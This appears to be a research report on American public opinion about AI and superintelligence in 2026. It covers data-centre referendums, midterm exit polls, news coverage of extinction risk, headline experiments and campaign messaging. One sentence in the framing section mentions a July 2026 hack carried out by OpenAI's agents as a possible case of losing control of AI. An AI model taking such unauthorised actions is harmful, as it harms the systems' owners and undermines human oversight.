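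Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city with a data centre project that Trump backed, held the first referendum of this kind in April 2026. Voters chose by roughly two to one to restrict future data centres, according to Katzenberger's *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (2026). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Governing notes that the measure had no formal opposition and that the developer had already withdrawn, so the margin may overstate the support a ban would get in a contested campaign.

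In November, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped to build them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also applied to other kinds of development.

These weren't 40 independent tests of national opinion. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and one Ohio town, Wilmington, voted on a data centre's rezoning in four referendums. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where there is already a dispute. Still, the results don't appear to be partisan. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the areas that passed restrictions.

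### Were these votes about superintelligence?

Most people who oppose data centres give local reasons. The researchers behind the August survey asked respondents to explain their views in their own words:

- 28% mentioned harm to the environment, such as the use of scarce water.
- 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise.
- 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills.

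Only the third group's answers come close to fear of superintelligence. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". But people asked about a building in their own community are likely to mention noise and water, and may have deeper worries about AI that they don't mention.

Some observers think data centres stand in for those worries. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and vote against. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and once managed a Republican Senate campaign, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices. Participants in focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's chief executive, called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. These broader fears are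 more about the AI that companies already sell, or might soon sell, than about a machine beyond human control.

CBS reports that in the exit polls, people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But among Democratic House voters, 88% opposed a data centre and 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society, so at least 23% opposed a data centre without thinking AI would mostly hurt society.

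Accounts of the exit polls also differ on the question's wording. CNN's analysis describes it as being about "AI data centers", while others refer to "AI and data centers". A voter who worries about superintelligence but doesn't object to data centers might answer "not a factor" to the first version and "crucial" to the second.

Michigan's Senate race came closest to a test of superintelligence as a campaign issue. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate, wanted to ban superintelligence and called AI the most important issue of the election (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). He won, but he had also tied AI to jobs and affordability, and Democrats were winning across the country, so his victory doesn't show that the ban gained him votes.

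### An AI election or an economic one?

Soon after the results, Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, called the midterms "AI's First Big Election" and wrote that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. Some evidence supports this. PBS News (2026), in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had tough policies on data centres in their platforms. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, thinks the issue also contributed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

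NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground races. The result comes from a Hart Research poll released by Climate Power, an environmental group with an interest in persuading politicians that opposing data centres wins elections. On AI as a whole, however, about half of Democrats' own House voters told CNN that neither party could handle it better.

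Economic discontent and dislike of Trump explain the national result better than concern about AI does. CBS News (2026) found that people who rated the economy badly voted Democratic, as did those whose finances had worsened over two years. Most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy. In CNN's poll, 98% of people who voted Democratic for the House disapproved of his presidency, while 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society.

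The two explanations overlap, because data centres can raise electricity prices. Someone angry about an electricity bill could tell an exit pollster that both data centres and the cost of living were crucial. Reason's article cites this overlap to argue that data centres mattered more than the October polls suggested. But the overlap makes it harder to attribute the result to concern about AI, since the same voter might not object to a data centre that lowered her bill.

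Democrats made data centres central to their campaigns in Ohio and Texas, two of the most prominent races, but this doesn't seem to have made voters there care much more about the issue than voters elsewhere. In Ohio, 55% called AI and data centres crucial or major, and in Texas 57% did, compared with 56% nationally and 53% in Mississippi, where a Democrat also won a Senate seat. One might expect a larger difference if these campaigns had decided the Ohio and Texas races, though they may still have changed which party voters there trusted on the issue.

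Republicans who changed their position on AI didn't always benefit. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make the state an "epicenter" of AI, then said it would stop issuing new data centre permits, and still lost. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called it a pause "in name only". Voters may have doubted that he had changed his mind, or they may have voted against him for other reasons.

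Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason. The magazine attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run these adverts, in which case the comparison would make the adverts look less effective than they were.

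If AI had moved every voter in Cygnal's 1% from a Republican to a Democrat, it would have widened the national gap between the parties by about two points. The exit polls imply that Democrats won about 55% of the House vote, a lead of roughly ten points. AI could have decided some close races, but Democrats would probably have won the House vote comfortably without it.

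## How do the media cover superintelligence, and does coverage change opinion?

News coverage of AI is mostly about jobs, politics, products and everyday misuse, and little of it mentions human extinction. Reading about extinction makes people rate the danger slightly higher for at least a few minutes, but there is little evidence on how long the effect lasts. Fear of extinction seems to have risen between late 2024 and September 2026, but nobody has measured how much of that rise came from the news.

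### How much of the news is about extinction?

The widest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers English-language news sites in 27 countries. It found 16,312 articles that described harm from AI. Of these, 7.2% mentioned an existential risk, such as the end of the human race or a loss of control leading to nuclear war. Harms to society, including lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, in 32.9%. Only 1.9% mentioned environmental damage.

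These percentages cover only articles that described a harm. Existential risk appeared in just under 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers started with.

Three other studies used different outlets and methods. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared six countries. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) looked at the lessons articles convey. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covered ten years of one newspaper.

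| Study | Outlets | Period | Coding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* | 168 news sites in 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o summarised and sorted each article's harms |
| Allaham and colleagues | 115 news sites in six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o sorted harms into seven risk categories |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East | January 2022 to September 2024 | GPT-4o and Gemini inferred each article's moral and tone |
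| Shen | Wall Street Journal | January 2016 to December 2025 | Keywords, then software that groups articles by shared vocabulary |

The 7.2% figure is approximate. The researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting with 1,060 examples coded by people. In the categories they kept, GPT-4o identified at least 70% of the relevant examples, but in some of these categories more than a third of the examples it included belonged elsewhere. Even if the true share were twice as high, societal harms would still appear far more often than extinction.

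Allaham and colleagues sorted articles more accurately with the same model, but their categories are less useful here. A fifth of American articles about harm fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which includes both human extinction and chatbot mistakes. Within this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about mass harm and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems. A similar difference appears in the 27-country study, where existential risks came up in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. This may help explain why Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI taking control in early 2026, though a gap of about two percentage points in coverage can't explain much.

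Both of these studies left out most articles behind paywalls. Shen's study helps fill that gap because it examines the Wall Street Journal, which charges its readers. The share of the newspaper's articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. When Shen matched the recurring topics to the same seven categories, AI system safety didn't emerge as a distinct theme. The newspaper may have seldom covered it, or the stories may have been scattered among other topics. The labels are also imprecise, because coverage that the method classed as "misinformation" peaked mainly with news about AI laws and policy.

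### Before and after ChatGPT

Worry about AI was increasing in news coverage before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A 2017 study of thirty years of New York Times coverage, described in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), found growing concern about loss of control alongside a consistently optimistic tone. A University of Nottingham blog post reports that more than 2,000 English-language news items mentioned both AI and existential risk between 2005 and 8 June 2023, with a clear increase from around 2017.

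ChatGPT made the coverage somewhat darker. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund analysed the situations that sentences about AI evoked, such as a warning, a crime or a deception. They found that the share of situations related to danger rose from 1.76% before the launch to 2.19% after it, an increase of about a quarter from a low base. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, online coverage of ChatGPT took off in January and February 2023, around the time that BuzzFeed and Microsoft announced plans to use the technology. Business news therefore seems to have helped drive the boom before the best-known warnings appeared.

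In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The next month, TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The 27-country study covers that summer, but its overall figure averages almost three years of coverage, so a short surge might not show up in it.

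No content analysis appears to have covered the incidents of 2026. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post alone drew over 110 million views on X, though fewer people must have seen it, since one person can account for several views. Many of them presumably read the post itself rather than a journalist's account, so even a thorough study of newspapers would miss much of what people saw that September.

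### Do journalists exaggerate the danger or repeat company promises?

Critics accuse the press of sensationalising AI. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, once called AI coverage "sensationalised crap", and the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented an "AI panic" in which journalists prominently feature claims about extinction. Freethink cites a headline about evil robots rising up like the Terminator. *Dream machine* (2026) blames online advertising, which rewards publishers for alarming their readers, but doesn't measure the effect. The content analyses suggest that sensational stories make up a small part of the coverage.

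Piper and Pearman give another reason to doubt that AI gets unusually alarming treatment. In North America, 33.1% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles from the same outlets that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all. AI coverage was much more negative there than in the other regions (12.8% to 14.7%), but so was news in general. After adjusting for tone, North America's lead in cautionary articles shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. Unlike the comparison with other news, this adjustment may go too far, because warning about AI itself makes an article more negative.

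There is better quantitative evidence for the opposite charge, that coverage is too uncritical of AI. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that in 2018 nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that treated AI as an economic subject. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, but Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in the New York Times from January to March 2024. Of the people the Times quoted on AI, 67% worked for commercial technology companies.

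A story about a new model will naturally quote the people who built it, and the 67% doesn't show whether reporters believed or challenged what they said. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found less hype than critics claim. The reporting often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its spread as inevitable but its outcome as open. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, thinks this served the technology companies anyway. A reader who believes superintelligence is inevitable may fear it and still see no point in banning it.

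The same article can be accused of both spreading alarm and relying on industry sources, since some of the most alarming claims come from company leaders and staff. A reporter who repeats Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk without questioning it does both.

### What do news organisations gain?

Predictions of extinction attract the attention that publishers need, but extinction appears in only 3% of AI articles, and one would expect far more if alarm were all that attracted readers. A column in To Vima claimed that an AI expert who doesn't emphasise existential risk is "condemned to invisibility", and gave Yann LeCun as an example. The Reuters Institute found that British and American news mentions of AI academics were concentrated among very few famous scholars, but this doesn't show that alarming views made them famous.

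Reporters also depend on companies for interviews, early access to products and explanations of how the products work. Reporters who expect to need this help again have a reason to soften their criticism. The high share of industry sources fits this explanation, but reporters would also rely heavily on those sources if they were simply writing about products.

Licensing deals create a more direct conflict of interest. Some publishers sell AI companies the right to use their articles, while others have sued over unlicensed copying, and either relationship could affect how they cover the industry. Researchers could test this by measuring how an outlet's coverage changed after it signed a deal and comparing that with the change over the same period at similar outlets that signed none. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for coverage of AI risk.

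News coverage often gives two sides equal space, but a debate between an enthusiast and someone who predicts catastrophe leaves out people with mixed views, such as Gary Marcus and the many researchers who are both hopeful and worried. One study described in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) identified four narratives in AI news, including one that balanced different risks, so some coverage doesn't follow this two-sided format.

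### How could coverage change opinion?

News can make people think about an issue more often without changing what they think of it, an effect known as agenda-setting. A pollster could detect it by checking whether AI rises in people's rankings of important issues when coverage increases. Very few voters ranked AI first in October 2026, even after weeks of warnings, so any effect on voters' top issue was small.

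Coverage can also influence how people interpret an event, an effect researchers call framing. A report on the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents could present it as an ordinary security failure or as an early case of people losing control of AI. An experiment could test the effect of framing by giving randomly assigned groups the same facts with a different emphasis. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and argue that nearer harms, such as lost jobs, engage people better than extinction does.

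The speaker may influence opinion more than the content of the story, because people who know little about superintelligence may adopt the view of a politician or scientist they trust. Researchers could test this by attributing the same statement to different speakers and checking whether it changed readers' opinions more when they trusted the speaker. Fear of extinction grew among liberals but not among conservatives, perhaps because the two groups trust different people or because they follow different news outlets.

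A Dutch study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), tried to link what people read to what they later believed. The researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed a panel repeatedly over that period. They estimated each person's exposure from how often that person used each outlet and what the outlet had published in the previous four weeks.

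More exposure made people more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of people with fairly high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on how large or how harmful people expected ChatGPT's impact on society to be. Their views became slightly more positive during the year.

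This is evidence for agenda-setting and against a strong effect on attitudes, but it has limits. Someone who reads a news site every day may skip its articles on AI, and such errors in measuring exposure would make a real effect harder to find. The average tone of the coverage also hardly changed, so there was little change in tone that could have shifted opinion. A warning that AI could kill everyone may also affect people more than an article about a chatbot.

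### What do headlines about extinction do?

The most informative experiments are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people from an online panel for three studies. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

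The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

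| Rating | Scale | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
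| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The effect on belief in existential risk is real but modest. A rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point. Participants answered in the same session, so the studies can't show whether the effect lasted even a day.

In Study 3, participants thought AI was less able and less likely to cause existential risks than immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read. More surprisingly, they thought existential risks, if they occurred, would have about the same impact as immediate harms such as biased decisions or lost jobs. Perhaps people found extinction so unlikely that they gave its impact a lower rating too, in which case their answers don't separate likelihood from impact as cleanly as the researchers hoped.

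### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. One version of this criticism is that people who hear about AI causing human extinction become less worried about discrimination, misinformation or job losses.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. The only evidence for this is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction. Study 3 didn't reproduce the drop, and its figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop that large. In Study 1, headlines about extinction even made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*,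 an essay that takes extinction risk seriously, welcomed the finding, and its title describes this pattern well.

The accusation can also be made about institutions. Even if the public can worry about several things at once, a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so a critic could argue that it displaced other subjects on official agendas.

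To support that argument, the critic would have to show what officials dropped. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) objects that people who make the argument often assume a cause without demonstrating it. For example, they may say that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, when ChatGPT could have caused both. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

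Newspapers also have limited space, but coverage of extinction seems to take up little of it. Replacing every mention of existential risk with a present harm in the articles covered by the 27-country study would have changed at most 7% of those about harm. This figure doesn't account for prominence, and a magazine cover may influence readers more than a dozen short reports.

### Films, books and a talk at Harvard

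Many people probably first encountered the idea of a machine that turns on its makers in films. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts complained that popular culture polarises views of AI and that most of its dominant stories come from science fiction. One also thought that superintelligence was easy to discuss because books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom told wonderful stories about it, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. These are experts' impressions of what affects audiences, not measurements. Podcast downloads and online video views show how far a message travelled, but they don't show whether it changed anyone's mind either.

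Surveys at Harvard University measured audience opinion before and after a book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

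*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 respondents' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI development went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these respondents, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Respondents chose from broad bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a change from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise.

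People who knew less about the subject changed more. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and the hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

The survey had no control group, so the talk may not have caused the whole increase. Some people may have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the report on his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, so the result is weak evidence of how the general public would react.

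Concern rose both in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and among the Harvard audience. The experiments had a control group, but participants read only a few headlines, whereas the Harvard audience heard an hour of argument without a control group for comparison. To test the effect of books and talks more strongly, researchers could randomly invite people to one of two events, only one of them about superintelligence, and ask for their views again several months later.

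## Which audiences do policy messages target, and what persuades them?

Campaigners give different messages about AI to lawmakers, workers, parents and voters of each party. Few messages that reached American voters in 2026 seem to have been about superintelligence. Election adverts concentrated on electricity bills, jobs and party loyalty. That may have been sensible, because in one test of campaign messages, warnings about jobs and children did best and warnings about extinction did worst. But most of the evidence shows what people already agree with, which doesn't reliably predict what would change their minds.

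### What election adverts told voters

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on adverts about data centres during the 2026 general election, according to the tracking firm AdImpact (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). Democrats spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. About $95 million of the total went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Almost all the adverts were negative.

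The parties had spent almost equally until the end of August. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) used AdImpact's data on races for governor, the House and the Senate, and found that a little over $22 million had supported Republican candidates and a little over $21 million Democrats. Both parties told voters that data centres got too many tax breaks and raised electricity bills. Michael Franz, who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, told NPR that the issue let Democrats raise environmental concerns and let Republicans stand up to big corporations.

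These sums are a small part of American political advertising. AdImpact projected spending of $11.6 billion for the whole election cycle, according to Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026), so the $173 million was about 1.5% of the total. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) reports that immigration and policing were the most common subjects of Senate race ads up to 2 August. Policing came up in 31% of broadcasts for Democrats and 36% for Republicans.

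Candidates rarely seem to have used data centres to talk about superintelligence. In *The AI Election* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic adverts about holding technology companies to account. Most adverts connected the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some warned about AI's dangers, and others promised to protect children.

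Tech Oversight argues that more than 130 campaigns choosing this message is strong evidence that it works, because campaigns test their messages carefully before paying to broadcast them. But campaigns also copy each other, and Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than those who didn't. An advert may also win votes without changing anyone's view of AI.

DeSmog's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) found that a group called Build American AI had bought at least $2.54 million of television advertising in Ohio to promote data centres to workers. One advert said that other people picture computers and servers, but that the group sees "electricians, engineers, manufacturers". It credited data centres with more than 95,000 jobs in the state. AdImpact couldn't identify any adverts that made an openly positive case for data centres,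 which may be because these didn't back a candidate. Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data centre adverts in Ohio, about eleven times as much as Build American AI.

### One industry, two party messages

AI super PACs have presented themselves to Republicans as allies of Donald Trump and to Democrats as his opponents. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates. One advert told Utah voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". Another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

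An earlier advert for Gober didn't mention AI. It described him as a Trump conservative and referred to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The super PAC behind it belongs to Leading the Future, a network that wants federal AI rules to replace state ones. A voter who liked the advert could therefore help elect an industry ally without having an opinion about AI.

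People who want stricter rules have their own super PACs. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded a network called Public First (not the London polling firm) to support candidates who favour regulation. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that another group, Tomorrow Together, put $2.5 million into adverts against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. All of these groups want to influence which candidates people vote for, and persuading people about superintelligence is at most a means to that end.

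### Baum's advice on misinformation

Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was considering whom to reach and how before ChatGPT existed. His *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) sets out ways to stop false claims from dominating the debate, and puts preventing false beliefs ahead of correcting them. Baum explains in *October Newsletter* that psychologists have found misinformation hard to correct once people have absorbed it.

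The paper *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) summarises his advice:

- **To prevent false beliefs**, educate prominent people, make spreading misinformation bad for a person's reputation, mobilise against institutions that spread it, draw media attention to constructive debate, and establish legal requirements.
- **To correct false beliefs**, build a consensus among experts and make people aware of it, address people's motives for believing the false claim, warn them about misinformation in advance, avoid close ties to polarising ideas, and explain both the false claim and the correction.

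AI researchers were another of Baum's audiences. In an earlier paper, he used research from environmental psychology to study how to motivate them to design AI that benefits society. Some researchers have since become campaigners themselves, as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed.

Later polls fit his advice about polarising ideas fairly well. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on controlling AI in June 2026, but they differed considerably on extinction by October, after Trump had attacked the warnings, although the questions weren't the same. A campaigner who needs votes from both parties has good reason to keep the issue from looking like a Democratic cause, which is harder when Democrats pay for most of the adverts.

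His advice about expert consensus is harder to follow, because AI researchers don't agree about the danger. A campaigner can truthfully say that many researchers take the risk seriously, but it would be misinformation to say that experts agree superintelligence would kill everyone.

Correcting false beliefs would also settle only part of the debate. Many people are wrong about whether companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is a question of fact, but nobody can yet check a forecast about whether it would destroy humanity. *AI Risk Skepticism* argues that waiting for proof of a catastrophe would be too dangerous. That is a good argument for precaution, but it doesn't show that a more optimistic forecast is false.

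Legal requirements are the riskiest item on Baum's list because a government that could penalise misinformation about superintelligence would have to decide which forecasts were false. An administration that considered warnings about superintelligence a hoax might use the law against the people giving them.

None of this evidence shows whether prevention works better than correction for beliefs about superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about AI in their experiments, but they didn't test advance warnings or later corrections.

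### Seismic's audience types

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, looked for the people most likely to take civic action on AI. In June 2025, it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), identified five groups that were closest to acting.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) identifies two audience types, Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, as especially receptive to messages about everyday harms. The first group's name suggests that a campaign for limits on AI shouldn't look for support only among people who dislike technology. That would fit Bryson Gillette's knowledge test, in which people who knew more about current AI were more worried about superhuman AI.

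Stone (2026) surveyed 2,911 adults and held five focus groups for *The UK AI Compass*, which divides people in a similar way. Stone objects to describing the public as simply excited or afraid, or for or against AI. Those labels would not fit someone who uses a chatbot every day but wants superintelligence banned.

Seismic's respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues think many people see AI as part of an economic and political system that is already making their lives harder. People on low incomes were more concerned about AI than others, and according to the paper, poorer people also tend to trust institutions less. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, a message about an unfair economy could reach people who would ignore one about AI.

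### Why might extinction be a weak message?

When Seismic tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. This result is more believable because it goes against the inclinations of the researchers, who say that warnings of mortal danger move them to act. But the test compared particular messages as well as subjects, so a message about jobs could beat one about extinction because it was better written.

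Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the result:

- People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and may reject a message that forces them to.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

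The first explanation looks weaker than the others. If people reliably rejected warnings about death, reading about extinction should not have increased their belief in the danger, but in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments it did, slightly. Anti-nuclear campaigners also mobilised huge numbers of people against a deadly threat. The paper's answer is that people in the 1980s knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This supports the third explanation, since it suggests people can face a mortal danger when they can picture it.

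Later events partly support the paper's conclusion. The paper noted in 2025 that hardly anyone searched online for "AI extinction". Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 showed that a warning about extinction can attract enormous attention, but a few weeks later very few voters put AI first when choosing a candidate.

The proposed alternative also has problems, including with accuracy. The paper recommends using the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It describes how news about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led people to search for "AI regulation", and acknowledges that such stories can make these deaths seem more common than they are. A campaigner who follows this advice could create the kind of false belief that Baum wanted to prevent.

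People who act on everyday harms may not end up supporting limits on superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about jobs and children to create demand for structural measures that also reduce larger risks, but the 2026 elections are a discouraging example. Opponents of data centres won almost every local contest, yet a town that refuses a building permit has not regulated what companies build elsewhere. A law that makes data centres pay for their own electricity might please angry customers and do nothing to prevent loss of control over AI. Requiring independent safety tests would help with both kinds of harm, so campaigners who use everyday messages would do better to ask for that.

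### Agreement isn't persuasion

A randomised test assigns people by chance to different messages, or to no message, and then compares their beliefs or actions. An ordinary poll asks everyone which statement they prefer, which doesn't show whether a statement changed anyone's mind. If 77% of people agree with a message but all of them agreed with it beforehand, it has persuaded nobody. Another message that only 40% like might have changed the minds of one person in ten, which would make it more useful to a campaign.

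*AI Principles* (2026) is a preference poll of 1,004 likely voters, conducted online on 19 and 20 February. For each of several themes, respondents read a cautious statement and an opposing one, then chose the one they agreed with more.

| Theme | Chose cautious statement | Chose opposing statement | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control and an off switch | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Children, family and relationships | 73% | 15% | 11% |
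| Personal freedom and data rights | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Companies' responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Monopolies and concentrated power | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| All of these themes together | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The themes did almost equally well, and most of the differences between them are too small to mean much given the margin of error of 4.7 points. Combining all five themes attracted only three points more support than human control alone. The themes therefore seem to appeal to largely the same people, so a campaign that adds children or company power to its message may not reach many new supporters.

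Seismic found much larger differences between messages about existential risk and messages about jobs or children, but *AI Principles* didn't include extinction or jobs in its pairs. Each of its cautious statements also combined several ideas, so someone who chose the first one may have wanted an off switch, or only wanted companies to be honest about their products.

When the same poll then asked people to rate individual principles, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. Almost a quarter weren't sure. Only 45% strongly agreed with the prohibition, compared with 67% who strongly agreed that humanity must stay in control of AI, so voters seem more confident about keeping control than about prohibition as a way to do it.

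People may have lost patience with the long list of principles. Between 1% and 4% strongly disagreed with each principle in the first group, compared with 8% to 10% in the fourth. Between those groups, 8% strongly disagreed with a principle that companies must not be allowed to exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Few voters can really think companies should be allowed to do this, so some were probably no longer reading carefully, and small differences between the later principles aren't worth interpreting.

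### Messages for parents, believers and security hawks

Child safety messages appeal to voters of all kinds, and parents have the most obvious reason to act on them. In a February 2026 poll by Echelon Insights, 86% of parents wanted the law to require chatbots to warn children before showing violent or abusive content, and 84% wanted parental controls. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites these results to support regulation. Parents who want such controls are asking for safer products, and many might be happy for companies to keep building more capable AI.

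Some principles also seem worded to appeal to religious people. In *AI Principles*, 72% agreed that AI should not replace the relationships that give life meaning, including "faith communities". Without separate results for religious respondents, this figure doesn't show whether the phrase persuaded anyone.

Arguments about national security can support either side. Leading the Future's advert for Gober cited competition with China as a reason to invest in technology. The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll presented foreign adversaries as a reason for caution, and respondents preferred the careful approach by a wide margin.

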